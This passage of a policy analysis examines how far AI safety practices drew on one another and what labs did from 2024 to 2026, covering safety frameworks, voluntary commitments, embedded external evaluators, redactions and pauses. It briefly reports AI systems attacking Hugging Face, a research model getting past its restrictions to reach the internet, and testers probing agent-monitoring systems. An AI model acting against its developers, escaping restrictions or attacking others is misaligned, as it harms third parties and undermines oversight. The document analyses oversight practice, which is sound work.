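The study did not define the efforts, so the fall does not show support for the practices on the 2023 lists. One expert may have pictured mandatory audits, another a ban on releasing certain models and a third better security at data centres. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a detailed one would anchor the answers. They acknowledged that experts may have imagined different policies, and that they had not asked which measures would work. They proposed a separate Delphi study to address that question.

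The experts did largely agree on who should act. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This fits the thresholds survey, in which respondents did not want companies to set the limits alone.

The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. People could volunteer to take part, and 163 of the 826 people the team invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation completed the survey. Many panellists also co-authored the paper.

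### How much the lists borrowed from one another

Risk assessment, audits and red teaming appear on one list after another. This would be strong evidence of agreement if each team had reached its list separately, but the teams borrowed heavily. Uuk and colleagues published the sources for each of their 27 measures:

| Source given for the measure | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Both the GovAI survey and the UK catalogue | 9 |
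| The GovAI survey but not the UK catalogue | 6 |
| The UK catalogue but not the GovAI survey | 6 |
| Neither | 6 |

Of the 27 measures, 21 drew on at least one of the two 2023 documents, as did seven of the eight priorities. Some measures that had divided experts in 2023 are not on the new list. For example, avoiding large jumps in capability was among the 37 measures rated before the California workshop but not among the final 27.

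The surveys also involved some of the same people. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 GovAI survey and the study by Uuk and colleagues. Schuett and Markus Anderljung, two of her co-authors on the GovAI survey, reviewed the Uuk study. Heim, another co-author of the GovAI survey, answered both 2024 surveys. Robert Trager answered the GovAI survey and later co-wrote the thresholds survey.

Despite the borrowing, the later ratings are fairly good evidence that support for outside scrutiny extends beyond the original group. Respondents could call a measure useless, and most of them seem to have been new. Only four people are named as respondents in both 2024 surveys, although many others stayed anonymous. The repeated appearance of the same practices on lists is much weaker evidence, because a practice may have entered the literature once and then been copied.

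The same caution applies to larger counts. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 documents and found testing and auditing in 12 of them. But the 13 include the GovAI survey, the UK catalogue and the study by Uuk and colleagues, which together supplied

51 + 170 + 28 = 249

of the measures, or 30%. The team had also found some of its documents by following the references in others, a method that naturally turns up related work. And the number of measures depends on how finely someone divides a text. This team extracted 170 from the UK catalogue, in which the Cambridge reviewers had counted 42 practices.

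Shared terms also don't guarantee a shared meaning. Saeri and colleagues found that documents used "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions by different people. Their category of testing and auditing ranged from formal audits to rewards for reporting bugs. An earlier draft, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), warned that an organisation could do almost anything about risk and believe, or claim, that it was practising risk management.

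Lists that are based on one another can also share gaps. Only 3 of the 13 documents included protections against conflicts of interest, such as limits on the financial stakes of people who make safety decisions, and these protections accounted for 8 of the 831 measures. Yet respondents to the thresholds survey agreed more strongly that conflicts of interest were a problem than with 96 of the other 97 statements.

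## What companies did about the agreed practices, 2024 to 2026

A company that lets outsiders examine its models, or stops work on one, gives stronger evidence of agreement than a survey respondent does, because the company has to give something up. But a company that publishes a safety framework may be responding to bad publicity, copying a rival or obeying the law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. A company may also neglect a practice it approves of because it thinks the practice costs too much.

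### What companies wrote down

At a second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

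METR had a stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and now tests models for some of the companies. But it quoted the policies at length, so readers can check its comparison. The table shows how many of the twelve policies contained each element.

| Element | Policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Ways to hold the company to its policy | 12 |
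| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| When and how often to run evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The three elements found in every policy are among the easiest to accept, because none of them sets conditions under which a company must stop. Only six companies had conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had conditions for neither. In August 2024, METR had found capability thresholds in every policy it studied, so the policies had fewer elements in common as more companies published them.

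The policies also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation and misaligned models, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's focused on more everyday harms, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. All three companies had a "frontier safety policy", but Cohere's and Google DeepMind's covered few of the same dangers.

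Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Magic, which makes coding models, had an illustrative threshold for biological weapons only, which a model would reach if it let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. A model that could guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Magic's.

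OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The baseline matters because if a company compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, each might add only a little and never cross the threshold, even as the total danger grew.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* looked for evidence of what 16 companies had done about the eight commitments that the first seven of them made in July 2023. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point if its published documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely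 because the commitments were ambiguous.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The scores add up to 252 of 480 available points, an average of 52.5%, though the two published versions of the study give 53% and 54%.

The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for protecting unreleased model weights. There were three indicators: describing cybersecurity for the weights, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. Eleven companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon, so the average was

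(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 = 17%

The low score shows mainly that the public could not check whether companies had kept this promise. It does not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected, because the researchers gave zero whenever they found too little public evidence. The companies had promised public reports for only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 also developed few models of their own and had little to protect.

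Among the other commitments, companies seemed readiest to report their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. All 16 did so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments, although nearly everyone in the GovAI survey had wanted outside red teams. The same two companies were the only ones that shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

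Some scores were probably too high. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, well above the later signatories, and the researchers suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. In 2023, Meta had similarly described the commitments as fitting its existing practices.

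### Outside testing before and after 2026

The GovAI statement on audits was only that companies should commission them before deploying powerful models. Some leading companies met that standard. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, along with its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). METR lists tests it ran before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which it summarised in June and September 2026.

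By then, some evaluators thought that this kind of testing came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders see the final version. For instance, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo, which began as a nonprofit and tests AI for deceptive behaviour, had a professional interest in closer access, but the events of that summer supported its case.

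OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Details of the attack alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research pointed out that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies therefore opened up under considerable pressure, and it is hard to know how far they would have done so without it.

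Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so outsiders would see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams did.

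A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment evaluations |
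| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, acknowledged in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It could ask for more, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Apollo's team could speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached them, the team had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

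OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though it still gave assessors far more access than ARC had in 2023, when its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4. Transluce could read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and METR was to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

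The four arrangements also served different purposes. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them make improvements, though it planned to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work is useful, but it falls short of an audit as Mökander and colleagues defined one, which gives the people concerned an independent verdict.

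Evaluators have better access, but there is still no settled way to judge what they find. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. More than three years earlier, participants in GovAI's workshop had complained that audit criteria were missing.

### What the evaluators could publish

Giving an evaluator extensive access does little to inform the public if the evaluator can publish little of what it finds. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports but kept the right to require redactions in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether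 it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's experience shows how much such terms can matter. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the redactions justified on balance. A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which was broader than the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

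METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it had to leave out. Readers knew roughly what was missing, but they had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race between companies, but keeping them secret would also protect a commercial lead.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In 2023 UK officials had wanted thresholds on which observers with the same information would agree. METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and a great deal of other internal data, but still did not share the company's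 view of whether the threshold had been crossed.

OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if a finding bears on whether to release a model, a delay could mean the public learns of the problem after the release.

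Transluce has some protection against quiet pressure from OpenAI. It takes no payment from the company, can report which requests for access the company refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves each staff member who takes part.

### Pausing

In the GovAI survey, 92% of respondents agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Eight of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 had conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

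Anthropic, one of those eight companies, had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. Participants in GovAI's workshop had predicted this difficulty in May 2023.

Anthropic's decision may be compatible with the survey's statement. "AGI labs should pause" could mean that each company should stop regardless of what the others do, or that all of them should stop together. A respondent who read it only the second way could agree with the statement in 2023 and approve of Anthropic's decision in 2026. But the commitment had value because it did not depend on other companies, and Anthropic withdrew it as the models were becoming more dangerous.

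OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since run its frontier training without live internet access. Eleven days is a real but modest delay for a company in a close race. The trigger also differed from the one in the survey. OpenAI paused because a model had got past its restrictions, whereas the survey statement concerned a company that finds dangerous capabilities and has to decide whether to continue. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop briefly without its rivals doing the same, but it is little evidence of whether one would stop for a year.

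### Use inside the company

Most respondents to the 2023 survey agreed that companies should treat internal use of a model like a release, though the statement ranked near the bottom of the list. By late 2026 companies were paying much more attention to the practice. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is close to what the survey statement proposed.

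Outsiders had also begun to examine internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

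The change probably came more from events than from persuasion. In 2023 unreleased models mostly answered questions, and few respondents would have pictured one doing much damage from inside a company. By 2026 companies were using agents that could act on their own, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what might go wrong before a release. An expert whose principles stayed the same could have supported the practice weakly in 2023 and strongly in 2026.

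The public still learns less about internal models than about released ones. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing the results, which will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
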